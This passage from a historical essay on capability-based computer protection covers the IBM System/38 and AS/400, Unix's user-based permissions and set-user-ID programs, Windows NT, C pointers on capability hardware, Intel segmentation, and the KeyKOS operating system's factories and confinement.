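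Intel's 432 also had complicated instructions that worked on objects, but its chips had to decode them every time a program ran. The System/38 translated each program once, before it ran. This took a great deal of software. Levy counted about 900,000 lines for the operating system and the products sold with it, plus 400,000 lines of low-level code.

The translator also became part of the protection system. It rejects instructions reserved for the operating system, according to the *IBM i5/OS V5R3 Validation Report* (2005) from the National Information Assurance Partnership, a US government program that evaluates commercial products. Customers have no other approved way to produce executable code, and IBM warns administrators not to install code that has bypassed the translator. The machine's security therefore depends on trusted software as well as on tags.

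### User profiles and two kinds of pointer

Each System/38 user had a profile, which listed the objects the user owned and any others the user could access. Like a C-list, a profile stored one row of the access matrix, but the row belonged to a user, and every program the user ran could normally access everything in it. Owners could add rights to other users' profiles and later revoke those rights, so Levy regarded the profiles as a standard access control list mechanism.

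A program still needed a pointer to reach an object. IBM provided two kinds:

| | Authorized pointer | Unauthorized pointer |
|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | object's identifier and access rights | object's identifier only |
| **Check on each use** | rights in the pointer | rights open to all users, then the user's profile |
| **If passed to another user** | gives the same access | gives whatever access that user already has |
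| **If the owner withdraws access** | still works | stops working |

If a manager gives a colleague an authorized pointer to a salary file, the colleague can use the pointer for as long as the file exists, even after moving to another department, and can give copies of it to other people. With an unauthorized pointer, the manager must also add the file to the colleague's profile, but can remove it when the colleague moves. Levy noted that none of the earlier systems in his survey let owners revoke access in this way.

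With unauthorized pointers, the system spent extra time checking the user's profile, and sharing a data structure made of many segments meant granting each user access to every segment separately. Authorized pointers avoided both problems, but only a user with special rights over an object could create an authorized pointer to it.

Neither kind of pointer did much to achieve least authority, because a program normally ran with all the authority of its caller's user profile. For example, a borrowed game on the System/38 could have accessed all the player's files.

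The System/38 had a form of protected procedure called profile adoption. A programmer could mark a program to run with its owner's profile as well as its caller's, so it could update a database that callers could not open themselves. But combining the two authorities could produce a confused deputy. If Tymshare's compiler had adopted the profile of the billing file's owner, a customer could still have overwritten the file by typing its name.

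### Why IBM took authority out of pointers

IBM had to take the capabilities out of the authorized pointers used by customers' programs to obtain a security rating called C2, according to Frank Soltis, one of the System/38's designers. "Thus, the AS/400 is NOT a capability-based machine," Soltis wrote in a reply that John Carr posted to a users' mailing list as *Capability Based Addressing* (1998).

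IBM removed authorized pointers from customers' programs in the third release of OS/400, before Version 2 came out in 1991. In November 1995, IEEE's *NSA NCSC to Push EPL Marketing, Commercial Evaluations; IBM AS/400 rated C2* reported that the AS/400 had received a C2 rating, which the US Defense Department used for systems that control access separately for each user and keep a record of what users do. The rating had some commercial value, since IBM advertised it in its product description, *Operating System/400 (5722-SS1)*.

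Soltis did not say which C2 requirement the pointers failed, but it was probably the rule that only authorized users may give access to someone who lacks it, because anyone holding an authorized pointer could pass it on. IBM had also come to see permanent, irrevocable access as a security weakness. Intermediaries that owners could disable would have made access revocable, but IBM already had user profiles, so the simplest solution was to use them for all access control.

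The operating system's own code kept the old kind of pointer, which can hold access rights. IBM's current manual page for *Resolve System Pointer (RSLVSP)*, the instruction that finds an object by name, still describes how to put these rights into a pointer, but the machine ignores that part of a request from an ordinary program. According to MC Press Online's *A Close Study of i5/OS Machine Interface (MI) Pointers*, a pointer has room for nine kinds of authority, which only the operating system and the code beneath it can set.

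Tags still prevent customers' programs from forging pointers, but the pointers these programs create only identify an object and do not authorize access to it. IBM i therefore uses access control lists to control what these programs can access, even though its hardware was designed for capabilities.

Its access rules have also become more like those of a conventional ACL system. The System/38 first checked whether an object was open to everyone, so an owner could not exclude one person from a public object. The current system looks for an entry for the user before it considers public access, and it stops at the first entry it finds, even if that entry gives too little access. An administrator can also give a user a special authority over all objects, which the system checks first.

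The AS/400 line continued for decades after this change, so its success is weak evidence that customers wanted capabilities and better evidence for the single-level store and the machine interface, which IBM kept.

### Moving to new processors

In 1995, IBM began replacing the AS/400's 48-bit processors with 64-bit processors based on the PowerPC. The new processors could not run code translated for the old ones. But a program object normally also contained the original machine-interface instructions, so the system could translate them again for the new hardware. Customers did not need to rewrite the program or even have its source code.

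This did not work for programs whose original instructions had been deleted, which had to be recompiled from source. Levy had noted that the machine no longer needed those instructions once it had created a program object, and that programmers could delete them to save space or protect their work.

The size of the System/38's pointers made the move to a 64-bit processor easier. The System/38's hardware handled only 48 bits of an address, and low-level code checked another 16 bits against a header stored with the segment. But IBM had made pointers 16 bytes long, with eight bytes for the address, so data structures containing pointers could keep the same layout on the new processor.

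In 1998, Simon Coulter, another contributor to the mailing list, cited the move as an example of "minimal pain". Soltis said that IBM could increase the address size again without changing customers' programs. The operating system would need some changes, because its pointers still used some of their bits for access rights.

IBM had already introduced faster hardware without changing the machine interface. IBM (1992) reported that a new two-processor model had two and a half times the computing power of the first AS/400s and kept the same software interface. In 2005 the National Information Assurance Partnership still wrote that IBM could replace everything below the machine interface without affecting users' programs.

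### Why businesses bought it

The long life of the product line is stronger evidence that the AS/400 sold well than IBM's own claim that customers around the world had accepted it "enthusiastically". IBM would have had little reason to keep designing processors for a machine that few people bought. Intel, by contrast, canceled the 432 five years after its release.

Software compatibility seems to have mattered greatly to the success of IBM's business computers. The System/38 could not directly run programs written for the simpler System/34 or its successor, the System/36, and it failed to displace them. The AS/400, which used the same basic architecture as the System/38, could run System/36 programs in a special environment and was much more successful. The architecture alone therefore cannot explain the difference in their success.

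The System/38 and AS/400 did not have to run software written for Unix or personal computers. Businesses used them for jobs such as processing orders and searching databases, and at first the System/38 offered only two programming languages, COBOL and RPG III, both designed for business. IBM supplied the processor, operating system and database, so it could design each to suit the others. COBOL and RPG programmers did not need to know about the machine's unusual pointers.

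The System/38 was not a severe test of capability hardware, because it had a narrow range of languages and uses. Levy thought that its commercial programs did not "stress the architecture". Its customers had little reason to write programs made of many small protected modules, the kind that caused trouble on Hydra and the 432.

IBM marketed the AS/400 mainly on convenience and dependability. At the launch, IBM (1988) presented it as a "total solution" that set new standards for "usability, performance, reliability, productivity, simplicity, and training". IBM's product description of OS/400 Version 2 begins with the productivity of users and programmers. The Rochester team won a US national quality award in 1990. Tagged pointers helped make the system reliable by stopping a faulty program from turning a wrong number into an address, but customers could value that reliability without knowing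 about the pointers.

Even so, IBM eventually had to support Unix software. By 1992 it planned to support parts of POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems. It later gave each process a separate memory space that programs could address with ordinary 8-byte pointers. It also added PASE, an environment that runs programs compiled for AIX, IBM's version of Unix. By then the AS/400 had an established base of business customers, so IBM could add Unix software to a machine they already used.

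## How Unix and the PC set the standard

By the time IBM added Unix support to the AS/400, Unix had become a standard that makers of very different machines had to accommodate. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie had begun it at Bell Laboratories in about 1969, three years after Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn published their proposal. A Unix program's authority comes from the account it runs under. Most personal computers had no protection for more than a decade before Windows NT adopted Unix's rule.

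### Users as the threat

Unix took its view of threats from earlier time-sharing systems such as Multics. Jack Dennis, co-author of the 1966 proposal, also worked on Multics. *Virtual Memory, Processes, and Sharing in Multics*, which he wrote with Daley, lists as one of the system's aims sharing programs and data "among users subject only to proper authorization". Designers worried mainly that one user would read or damage another's files, and much less that a program would harm the person running it.

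This was a reasonable bet at Bell Laboratories. *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* (Ritchie and Thompson) mentions that users had written all the machine's games and small utilities locally. In *On the Security of UNIX* (1977), Ritchie admitted that the developers had not had security in mind "in any realistic sense", and thought the same was true of most systems. He had not had to deal with malicious users. Unix commands traditionally created files that everyone could read and write, though by 1977 the default stopped people outside the owner's group from writing to them.

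The basic mechanism works as follows:

1. When someone logs in, the system checks the password, gives the new process that person's user ID (an identification number) and starts the shell.
2. For each command, the shell makes a copy of itself, which has the same user ID and then runs the command's program.
3. When the program asks for a file by name, the kernel compares the process's user ID with that of the file's owner.
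4. If they match, the kernel applies three permission bits (read, write and execute) that the owner has set for his or her own use. If not, it applies three bits for the owner's group or three for everybody else.

The nine bits amount to a very short ACL with three entries. Nothing in these steps depends on which program is asking.

In his patent *Protection of data file contents*, filed in 1973, Ritchie (1979) explained why he wanted something simple. He conceded that Lampson's 1969 scheme, parts of which CAL-TSS used, solved the problem in general, but called it "so complex that it has not found wide acceptance".

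One account, the super-user, was exempt from the usual checks on files. Ritchie considered this a blemish on any protection scheme, and the problem grew as Unix reserved more operations for the super-user. For example, a web server traditionally had to start as the super-user to receive connections on port 80, the standard port for web pages. This also gave it the power to wipe out the whole file system, according to notes from the University of Pisa. Linux, a later Unix-like system, divided the super-user's powers into about 40 parts called "capabilities", but these are not capabilities in the usual sense because they do not identify objects.

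### Set-user-ID programs

Nine bits cannot express every reasonable rule. In Ritchie's example, an accounting file records how much computer time each person has used, and each person should be able to see only his or her own record. Ritchie's solution was a tenth bit, called set-user-ID:

1. The owner of the accounting file writes a program that shows one person's record, and sets this bit on the program.
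2. A customer runs the program. Because of the bit, the kernel checks the program's requests against the owner's user ID instead of the customer's.
3. The program opens the accounting file. It asks the kernel who the customer really is and shows only the matching record.
4. When the program ends, the customer's own user ID applies again.

Set-user-ID does much the same job as a protected procedure, and any user can set it up without an administrator. But the program can access everything its owner can, whereas an entry capability in the 1966 proposal could lead to a C-list containing only the accounting file. The caller can still pass in file names, which is how Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records. Bellovin (2016) told students at Columbia University that set-user-ID was both a major step toward least privilege and a serious risk.

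An early Unix mail program had the same fault as the compiler. It ran as the super-user so it could deliver mail to people who had protected their directories. Ritchie explained that anyone could therefore mail himself another person's private file. A user could also create a link to the password file, named as a mailbox, and mail it a line that created a new super-user login.

Adding a permission check does not always help. Stanford's course describes xterm, a terminal program that ran as the super-user and could save a session to a file. It checked whether the real user was allowed to write to the named file, then opened it. Between those steps, an attacker could replace the file with a link to the password file, which xterm would then overwrite. Truscott and Ellis wrote in *On the Correctness of Set-User-ID programs* (1981) that they knew of no document explaining how to write set-user-ID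 programs securely, although many programs already depended on the feature.

### File descriptors

Once a program has opened a file, it uses a file descriptor, the Unix counterpart of an entry in a C-list. Changing what the name it opened refers to does not change which file the program is using.

A process passes its descriptors to any process it creates, and the shell uses this to connect programs. Suppose a user types `ls > there` to save a list of files. The shell copies itself, and the copy closes descriptor 1, which normally leads to the user's terminal. The copy then opens the file `there`, which becomes descriptor 1 because Unix assigns the lowest free number. It then runs `ls`, which writes to descriptor 1 as usual and needs no code for choosing an output file.

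In the 1970s, a Unix process could pass descriptors only to its descendants. Later versions let unrelated processes send them to each other, which the essay *delegation of authority from the systems programming perspective* counts as a genuine use of capabilities. But `ls`, like `cat`, still runs with all its user's authority. Capsicum, which was later added to the FreeBSD version of Unix, lets a program give up that wider access.

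### From Bell Laboratories to the universities

Thompson and Ritchie persuaded Bell Laboratories to buy them a PDP-11 minicomputer by offering to produce software for typing patent applications. According to a column from the computing association USENIX, the machine cost $65,000 and had 24 kilobytes of memory, of which Unix took up 16. By the time Ritchie and Thompson revised their 1974 article a few years later, Unix could run on hardware costing $40,000 and had more than 600 installations. They had spent less than two person-years on the main system software, under a tenth of the effort that went into CAL-TSS.

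In 1973 the developers rewrote Unix in the programming language C. The new version was about a third larger but easier to understand and change, and it depended less on one machine's instructions. System 250, CAP and the 432 all relied on special hardware for protection. Unix needed only a privileged mode and a way to keep processes out of each other's memory, and it had first run on machines with neither.

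AT&T's licensing also helped Unix spread. A 1956 antitrust settlement kept the company out of the computer business, so it licensed Unix to universities for a small fee, with the source code but without support. Students learned and improved the system, most influentially at Berkeley, which had abandoned CAL-TSS in 1971. Users of Berkeley's version still needed an agreement with AT&T, according to a notice on Berkeley's copy of Ritchie and Thompson's article.

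The best-known explanation for Unix's success is *The Rise of Worse is Better*, by the Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel. He contrasted designers who insist on doing "the right thing" with Unix's designers, who wanted above all to keep the implementation simple. His example is an interrupt that arrives during a long system call. A designer from MIT thought the system should back out and restart the call without involving the program. Unix sometimes returned an error code instead, and the program had to try again. Gabriel argued that simple software spreads first because it runs on small, slow machines and is easy to move to new ones, and that its users get used to its faults and programmers improve it later.

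Unix's protection fits this pattern. The kernel only has to compare a few numbers, while whoever writes a set-user-ID program has to do the hard work. CAL-TSS, which took far more work and never went into full service, looks like the losing side in Gabriel's story. But Gabriel was writing mainly about Lisp, and he deliberately caricatured the Unix approach. He also attacked his own thesis under a pseudonym in the winter of 1991–92.

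### The IBM PC and Windows NT

IBM launched its PC in 1981 with no protection. Its usual operating system, Microsoft's MS-DOS, had no user accounts, and any program could overwrite the operating system. Only one person used the machine at a time, so there were no other users to guard against.

The first versions of Unix had also lacked memory protection, but its developers added it while they had few users and little software to convert. By the time Microsoft tried to do the same, PC owners had a huge number of DOS programs, many of which controlled the hardware directly.

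Windows NT, released in 1993, had user accounts and protected memory. The access control list (ACL) on an NT file could list particular people and groups, which made it more precise than Unix's nine permission bits. But a program still ran with the authority of the user who started it, which was often more than the program needed. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that NT's access controls were "often irrelevant" because most applications either ran with administrator privilege or needed dangerously powerful services switched on.

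### Why C suits capability hardware badly

C spread with Unix, and C programmers came to treat memory as a single row of bytes and a pointer, which holds the location of some data, as an ordinary number. *Beyond the PDP-11* (Chisnall, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) traced this habit to C's first machine. The C standard does not guarantee that such code will work, because it divides memory into separate objects and mostly leaves undefined what happens when pointer arithmetic goes outside one. However, nearly all compilers have behaved much like the original one, and a great deal of software relies on that.

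On capability hardware, a pointer is a protected token that a program cannot produce by arithmetic. In a chain of records that a program can follow in either direction, each record normally holds two pointers, one to the previous record and one to the next. To save space, a programmer can instead store a single number that combines both addresses with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. If the neighbors are at addresses 12 and 10, the stored number is 6. A program coming from address 12 combines 12 with 6 and gets 10, the address of the next record. An ordinary processor lets the program use that address, but a processor with tagged memory blocks it because the 10 came from arithmetic and has no tag.

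Chisnall and colleagues thought this trick had become very uncommon, but found that related ones had not. They used a modified compiler to search 13 popular C packages, containing 1.9 million lines, for habits that might fail on a machine with memory protection of this kind. These were some of the results:

| Habit | Cases found |
|---|---|
| Removing a pointer's read-only marking | 2,491 |
| Subtracting from a pointer | 2,236 |
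| Moving a pointer outside its object and then back | 1,557 |
| Changing individual bits of a pointer, for example to store extra data there | 371 |
| Doing other arithmetic on a pointer as an integer | 201 |
| Storing a pointer in an integer variable | 197 |

Subtracting from a pointer was a problem on an early version of CHERI, the capability design that Cambridge helped develop. Adding to a pointer moved the start of its permitted range forward, so subtracting would have given the program access to memory it had just given up. The designers fixed this by storing the pointer's current position separately from its range. The new version could support, with some restrictions, all the programming habits they considered important for existing software, so C makes capability hardware harder to design but not impossible.

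Pointers that carry a range and access rights are also larger than plain addresses. *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake* (2025) asked developers to review a change that assumed every pointer was 32 or 64 bits long. The developers struggled to work out whether C's `sizeof` operator would give the size of the address or of the whole capability. In *Strict Capabilities with a PNVI Escape Hatch* (2026), Li, Phaye and colleagues still found that programmers often had to rewrite low-level code for capability systems. They proposed letting programs manipulate some pointers as numbers if the system checks the result before the program uses it to access memory.

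These difficulties made capability machines harder to introduce once most systems software was written in C. They do not explain what happened earlier to CAL-TSS, CAP or Hydra, which had little or no C software to run.

### Intel's unused segments

Intel's mainstream processors are a useful test case because they put protection hardware in machines people were already buying. The 286, introduced in 1982, gave each process a table of the memory segments it could use. The operating system recorded each segment's length and the kinds of access allowed, and a program referred to a segment by its position in the table. The table was close to a C-list, although it covered little besides memory. The 286 also had four privilege levels, called rings.

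Programmers disliked it. A segment could hold only 64 kilobytes, so larger data had to be split up. In Anton Ertl's newsgroup thread *286 and 386* (2022), John Levine recalled working hard to avoid switching segments because switching was so slow. Another contributor, Timothy McCaffrey, said that every protected operating system he had used on the 286 ignored two of the four rings.

Motorola's rival 68000 let programs address memory as one large, flat space. Programmers "loved that", Intel's Dave House recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Intel Crush Oral History Panel* (2014). Ertl's thread quotes another Intel engineer, Jim Slager, who remembered praising the 286's features to a colleague. The colleague asked, "Don't they just really want large address spaces?" Slager later admitted that the colleague had been completely right.

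DOS was another obstacle because its programs needed the processor's older "real" mode, which had no protection. According to the OS/2 Museum's *A Brief History of Unreal Mode*, Intel did not design the 286 to return to real mode after entering protected mode. An operating system that used protected mode therefore had trouble running the programs customers already owned.

The 386 followed in 1985. A participant in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) remembered it as an unofficial idea for a fully compatible chip. The success of the IBM PC made it Intel's most important project. Jill Leukhardt, who worked on the chip, says in an interview quoted by Blade that the designers also wanted it to run Unix well. That was one reason they let it work as a flat 32-bit machine.

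A 386 segment could be as large as 4 gigabytes, so an operating system could make one segment cover all of memory and then ignore segmentation. Such a system used paging to keep processes apart. Paging divides memory into small blocks and gives each process its own map of them. Linux began on the 386 and relied on paging, according to *The Intel i386 turns 40 years old* in Tom's Hardware. A 1990 programming article, *Accessing Hardware from 80386 Protected Mode*, advised readers to think of the chip as a 32-bit version of the 8086, because its complexities took months to appreciate.

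The 286 is a poor test of demand for protection, because its segments were too small and slow. The 386 is a better test, since it removed the size limit and most systems still didn't use segment protection. But switching segments was still slow, and each table had room for only 8,192 segments, too few for a large program to put every object in its own. A good implementation might have attracted more users. OS/2 and Xenix, an early PC version of Unix, did use the 286's segments. According to a forum commenter called nickpsecurity, two high-security systems, GEMSOS and STOP, used Intel's protection features extensively.

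### Why a vendor would choose the less safe system

Anderson argued that software companies often have good commercial reasons to neglect security. A computer platform becomes more valuable as more people use it, and switching to another is expensive, so one company may win most of the market. Companies therefore have reason to launch early and fix problems later, an approach he summed up as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". They also have to attract developers, whose applications bring in customers. Compulsory security makes developers' work harder and the platform less attractive to them.

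In a hypothetical example, a vendor can sell either of two systems at the same price. The safer one limits each program to the files it needs, a protection worth $150 to a typical buyer. Each application available for a system adds $10 to its value to the buyer.

| | Applications | Value of applications | Value of safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Less safe system** | 50 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
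| **Safer system** | 5 | $50 | $150 | $200 |

Buyers choose the less safe system, even though they would prefer the safer one if both had the same applications. The safer system needs 36 applications before buyers will choose it. Suppose it costs a developer $100,000 to convert an application, and the developer earns $20 from each buyer of the system. The developer needs 5,000 buyers to break even, but the system will have hardly any until 36 applications are available. The vendor therefore sells the less safe system. If the less safe system has 80 applications a year later, the safer one will need 66 for buyers to choose it.

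The vendor could make the old applications run on the safer system. But those applications were written to run with access to all the user's files, so running them there would give the buyer little extra safety.

Buyers may also undervalue safety because some of the benefit goes to other people. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers from viruses but would hardly spend $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack someone else.

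Anderson supported his argument with examples rather than measurements. The argument explains why user-based authority was hard to displace once Unix and the PC had large collections of software, but not why Unix originally used it, when the system had only a few users at Bell Laboratories. A vendor can also get around a lack of outside applications by selling to customers who need few of them, as IBM did with the System/38.

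### Was ambient authority simply easier?

Another explanation is that people preferred ambient authority because it is convenient. A user can type any file name and the program will open it, without anyone arranging access beforehand. Ritchie's complaint about the complexity of Lampson's scheme supports this view, as does the habit of running Windows NT applications with administrator privilege even though NT had finer controls that developers could have used.

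But one of the most convenient parts of Unix works by passing capabilities. When a user redirects output to a file with `>` or sends one program's output to another through a pipe, the shell passes the programs descriptors for files or channels that are already open. Users type no more than they would with a file name, and programmers write less code. Stanford's lecturers remark that people will happily use capabilities if they are called "file descriptors" or "Java pointers".

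Ambient authority is also hard to use when a program has to act for two parties at once. Stanford's example is SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. One early version needed super-user privileges to read a secret key, but it also had to read the user's files. Its programmers were careful to make it give up the privileges before opening them, but on some systems the user could then attach a debugger and take the key from memory. They eventually split the program into three processes.

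Convenience therefore explains part of the outcome, mainly for programs that do ordinary work for one trusted user. Ambient authority was easy largely because existing software already depended on it. Stanford's lecturers note that a capability interface to the kernel requires changes throughout application software. Those changes would be needed even if the new interface were just as simple to use. The essay on delegation suggests a further reason, that most systems programmers never learned about capabilities because researchers explained them poorly outside their own field.

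## KeyKOS and EROS

CAL-TSS and Hydra enforced capabilities in software, and their designers blamed ordinary hardware for much of the resulting slowness. KeyKOS and EROS also ran on ordinary hardware, but their domain crossings were far faster. KeyKOS went into commercial use on IBM mainframes in the early 1980s, and EROS brought its design to PCs in the 1990s.

### Rival customers on one mainframe

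Tymshare, the company whose Fortran compiler overwrote its billing records, started the KeyKOS project in 1975 under the name GNOSIS. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues, 1992), Tymshare built a new system because it wanted to charge for computing more accurately than any existing system allowed, run around the clock, and let customers who distrusted one another share a machine.

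In *Computer security system*, a patent granted in 1986, Hardy called the guiding principle "mutual distrust". Each user assumes that all the others, including some of the system's own programmers, may be hostile. On most systems, customers had to trust whoever wrote each program they ran, because it could read all their files. Hardy wanted them to be able to use a program without worrying that it would steal their data.

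### Pages, nodes and domains

KeyKOS kept everything in two kinds of storage unit. A page held 4,096 bytes of data or program code, and a node held 16 capabilities, which KeyKOS called keys. Only the kernel could directly access the bits inside a node. Programs referred to capabilities by slot number, so the hardware did not need tagged memory.

In KeyKOS, the word "domain" meant a running program together with its memory and the capabilities it held. A domain usually ran one program for its whole life and acted as a single object, such as a queue or a directory. One domain called another as follows:

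1. The caller chose a capability for the service it wanted. It put together a message containing a code for the operation, up to 4,096 bytes of data and up to three capabilities.
2. The kernel added a fourth capability, called a resume key, which let the service reply. It then suspended the caller.
3. If the service was busy, the caller waited in a queue. Otherwise the kernel copied the message across and started the service, which could use its own capabilities and those in the message but nothing else of the caller's.
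4. The service replied with the resume key. The kernel restarted the caller and canceled every copy of that key, so the service could not reply twice.

The service could not tell who had called it, but when it issued a capability, it could include an eight-bit number that the kernel delivered with every message sent through that capability. The service could use this number to give different groups of customers different rights, much as services on MIT's PDP-1 had used a six-bit number to tell objects apart.

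*Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) reports that passing control to another domain took about 200 instructions on an IBM 370. By 1992 Bomberger and colleagues had reduced this to 90. A call on Hydra took as long as executing 7,000 to 11,000 instructions. Instructions on the two machines did different amounts of work, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

Most of the saving came from not building a new domain for each call, as Hydra did. In KeyKOS, the service already existed and was waiting for a message. But a domain could serve only one caller at a time, so a service that many people needed at once, such as a compiler, had to create a new domain for each job.

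Even 90 instructions was too much for a very small procedure. In *KeyKOS Architecture*, Hardy (1985) noted that KeyKOS objects were much larger than Smalltalk objects, which averaged about 50 bytes. KeyKOS therefore did not give every procedure its own domain, as Intel's 432 did. It put boundaries around larger pieces of software, which could use ordinary procedure calls internally.

Programs written for KeyKOS started with very little authority. A user's command interpreter held a capability for the user's directory, but the programs it started did not. For a program to work on some data, the user had to pass it a capability for that data. Unlike on Unix or the System/38, a borrowed game could not have searched the player's files.

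### Selling space and time

Tymshare needed to divide a machine's storage and processor time among its customers. A service called a space bank gave out pages and nodes. A department that paid for a megabyte of storage would receive a capability for a bank with 256 pages, and could set up smaller banks for its own staff. When someone returned a page to the bank, the kernel canceled all remaining capabilities for it, so nobody could use them to access the next owner's data.

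Meters did the same for processor time. Every domain needed a capability for a meter, and each meter drew on another above it, up to a single meter for the whole machine. The time a domain used counted against every meter in the chain. When a meter ran out, the kernel suspended the domain and called the meter's keeper, a program that could add more time. Scheduling policy could therefore stay outside the kernel, as Hydra's designers had also wanted.

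This was a much simpler way to share out resources than CAP's unused process tree, but few customers seem to have used it. Schnabel (2019), in *Questions about KeyKOS*, asked the system's developers about it on a mailing list. Bill Frantz, one of the original team, replied that KeyKOS ran only custom applications that each took up an entire real or virtual machine, so the meters did not get heavy use. Commercial experience with KeyKOS therefore provides little evidence of how well it would have kept rival customers apart on a shared machine.

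### Saving the whole system

CAL-TSS could not save its C-lists to disk. KeyKOS avoided the problem with a single-level store like the System/38's, but it also preserved running programs. Every few minutes it took a checkpoint, a snapshot of the entire system:

1. The kernel briefly stopped every domain and searched memory for pages that had changed. It wrote nothing to disk during the pause.
2. It restarted the domains and copied the changed pages to one of two reserved areas on disk.
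3. When the copy was complete, it became the state from which the machine would restart after a failure.
4. The kernel gradually moved the pages from the reserved area to their permanent places on disk. The next checkpoint used the other area.

A power failure during this process did no damage, because the last complete snapshot was still on disk. If a program had changed one page of a file and was about to change another, it changed the second page after the restart. Users lost at most the work done since the last checkpoint. Database programs that had to preserve even that work could make the kernel save a particular page immediately.

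The kernel kept no important information of its own. Its internal tables were copies of data in pages and nodes, and it could discard and rebuild them at any time. At the UniForum trade show in 1990, Key Logic, the company that took over KeyKOS, let visitors ask its staff to unplug a machine. Within 30 seconds of the power returning, the same windows were back on the screen and the programs were running again. Bomberger and colleagues also reported that several IBM mainframes had run for more than three years without a logical interruption, despite power failures.

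### Running a secret program on secret data

A taxpayer who borrows a tax program wants to keep income figures private, and the program's author may want to keep the program secret. Usually one of them has to give way, either by handing over the figures or by handing over the program. Hardy's patent describes a way to protect both, using a special domain called a factory, which makes other domains. If a company had written the tax program, it would work like this:

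1. The company puts the program in a new factory, along with any capabilities the program needs, and seals it. As Hardy explains, sealing takes away almost all of the company's own access to the factory.
2. The company gives the taxpayer a capability that can ask the factory for a new domain but cannot read the program.
3. The taxpayer has a trusted factory inspect the company's factory for any capability that could carry data out.
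4. If it finds none, the taxpayer orders a domain from the company's factory and supplies the storage from his or her own space bank.
5. The taxpayer sends the income figures to the new domain, which replies with the tax due.

The program cannot send the figures to the company because it has no capability that leads there. The taxpayer cannot copy the program because a capability for the new domain only lets its holder send messages to that domain. Although the taxpayer owns the storage, the space bank gives out each page only once, so the taxpayer can destroy the domain but cannot use the bank to read its code.

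The inspection only has to check the capabilities in the factory, which is far easier than analyzing the program. Capabilities are easy to find because KeyKOS kept them apart from data. Suppose the company had included a capability for its own space bank, so that the program could store copies of people's income figures there. Rajunas and colleagues called such a capability a hole. The inspection would reveal it, and the taxpayer could refuse to use the factory. A user could also accept a particular hole, such as a connection to a trusted service that charged for each use.

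Factories could safely contain capabilities that only allowed reading. The tax program might need a large set of tax tables, stored as a tree in which one node led to others. An ordinary read-only capability for the top node would have been unsafe because the program could have used it to fetch an unrestricted capability for a node further down and then hidden data there. KeyKOS therefore had a "sense key", which weakened every capability fetched through it so that the program could read the entire tree but not change it.

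A domain created by a factory could retain data between calls, unlike a confined procedure on Hydra, because it wrote the data in the user's storage. Miller and colleagues note that even Paul Karger, who argued that capability systems were fundamentally unable to confine programs, accepted that KeyKOS did so with factories.

Confinement in KeyKOS had two limits. It depended on about 50,000 lines of trusted code, half in the kernel and half in domains such as the space bank. A confined program could also leak information through timing. For example, it could choose whether to read a shared page, and an outside program could time its own access to the page to see whether it was already in memory. Rajunas and colleagues thought other activity on the machine would tend to hide such signals. They believed giving each program a simulated clock would close these channels, but IBM had built the necessary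 hardware change only as an experiment.

### Unix as a KeyKOS program

Because the kernel had no files, user accounts or system calls of the usual kind, other operating systems could run on top of it as ordinary programs. Tymshare and Key Logic ran versions of several IBM systems this way, and in the mid-1980s the developers did most of their programming in one of them.

In July 1990 Key Logic began a Unix version called KeyNIX for the Luna/88K, a workstation made by the Japanese company Omron. One developer wrote it in six months, without consulting the source code of Unix. Each Unix program ran in its own domain and had its own copy of a program called the Unix Keeper. When a Unix program made a system call, this happened:

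1. The KeyKOS kernel did not recognize the call, so it stopped the program and treated the call as an error.
2. It sent the Unix Keeper a message containing the program's registers and a capability for restarting it.
3. The keeper worked out what the program wanted. It did the job itself or called other domains, such as those that represented files.
4. It put the answer in the program's registers and restarted it.

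A fault in one keeper was meant to affect only one program, although all the keepers shared the tables of processes and open files. Bomberger and colleagues compared KeyNIX with Omron's own version of Unix, which was based on Mach 2.5, an operating system from Carnegie-Mellon:

| Test | KeyNIX | Mach 2.5 | Faster system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the process's own number | 12,000 per second | 30,000 per second | Mach, 2.5 times |
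| Open and close a file | 714 per second | 2,777 per second | Mach, 3.9 times |
| Create a process and end it | 64 per second | 10 per second | KeyNIX, 6.4 times |
| Start a new program in a process | 151 per second | 12 per second | KeyNIX, over 11 times |
| Enlarge and shrink a program's memory | 2,564 per second | 181 per second | KeyNIX, 14 times |
| Send data through a pipe and back | 0.59 MB per second | 1.05 MB per second | Mach, 1.8 times |
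| Write and read a 1 MB file ten times | 4 seconds | 26 seconds | KeyNIX, 6.5 times |

The slow results came from switching between domains. Requesting the process number takes almost no work, so the time was spent switching to the keeper and back. Opening a file was slow because KeyNIX made every file and directory a separate domain, which added four switches to the most heavily used part of file lookup. Pipes needed extra domains at both ends because a domain waiting for a reply could not receive Unix signals, which can arrive at any time.

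The fast results have less to do with capabilities. KeyKOS wrote to disk only in large, well-organized batches, and Key Logic had worked hard to make domain creation fast. The developers called the comparison limited. KeyNIX had no networking and left out system calls that its test programs did not need. But according to Bomberger and colleagues, someone editing text and running commands would not have noticed a significant speed difference between the two systems.

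The developers had deliberately used too many domains in places to find out where the approach would fail. To speed up file opening, they preferred to put a file system's whole directory structure in one domain, and they acknowledged that their proposed improvements were compromises. Hydra's programmers had also made domains bigger to save time, though they would have needed to do this far less often on KeyKOS.

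KeyNIX showed that a capability system could run existing Unix software, including compilers and the X Window graphical system. Some programs had to be relinked, but their source code did not have to change. But a Unix program on KeyNIX still opened files by name, and its keeper held a capability for the root of the file system. Customers who moved their old programs to KeyNIX would have gained a more reliable machine, but those programs would still have had more authority than they needed.

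### From Tymshare to Key Logic

KeyKOS was first used commercially in the early 1980s, though sources disagree on the year. Bomberger and colleagues say it was running on an IBM 4341 mainframe in January 1983. Agorics' *KeyKOS Documentation* (2001) gives 1981 and describes a secure server that processed credit card transactions while running other applications.

In 1984 Tymshare's owners sold the company to the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The Computer History Museum's *Tymshare, Inc* attributes the sale to a recession and changing markets. KeyKOS had barely entered service, so it probably did not cause the sale. But the sale took the system away from the business Tymshare had designed it for.

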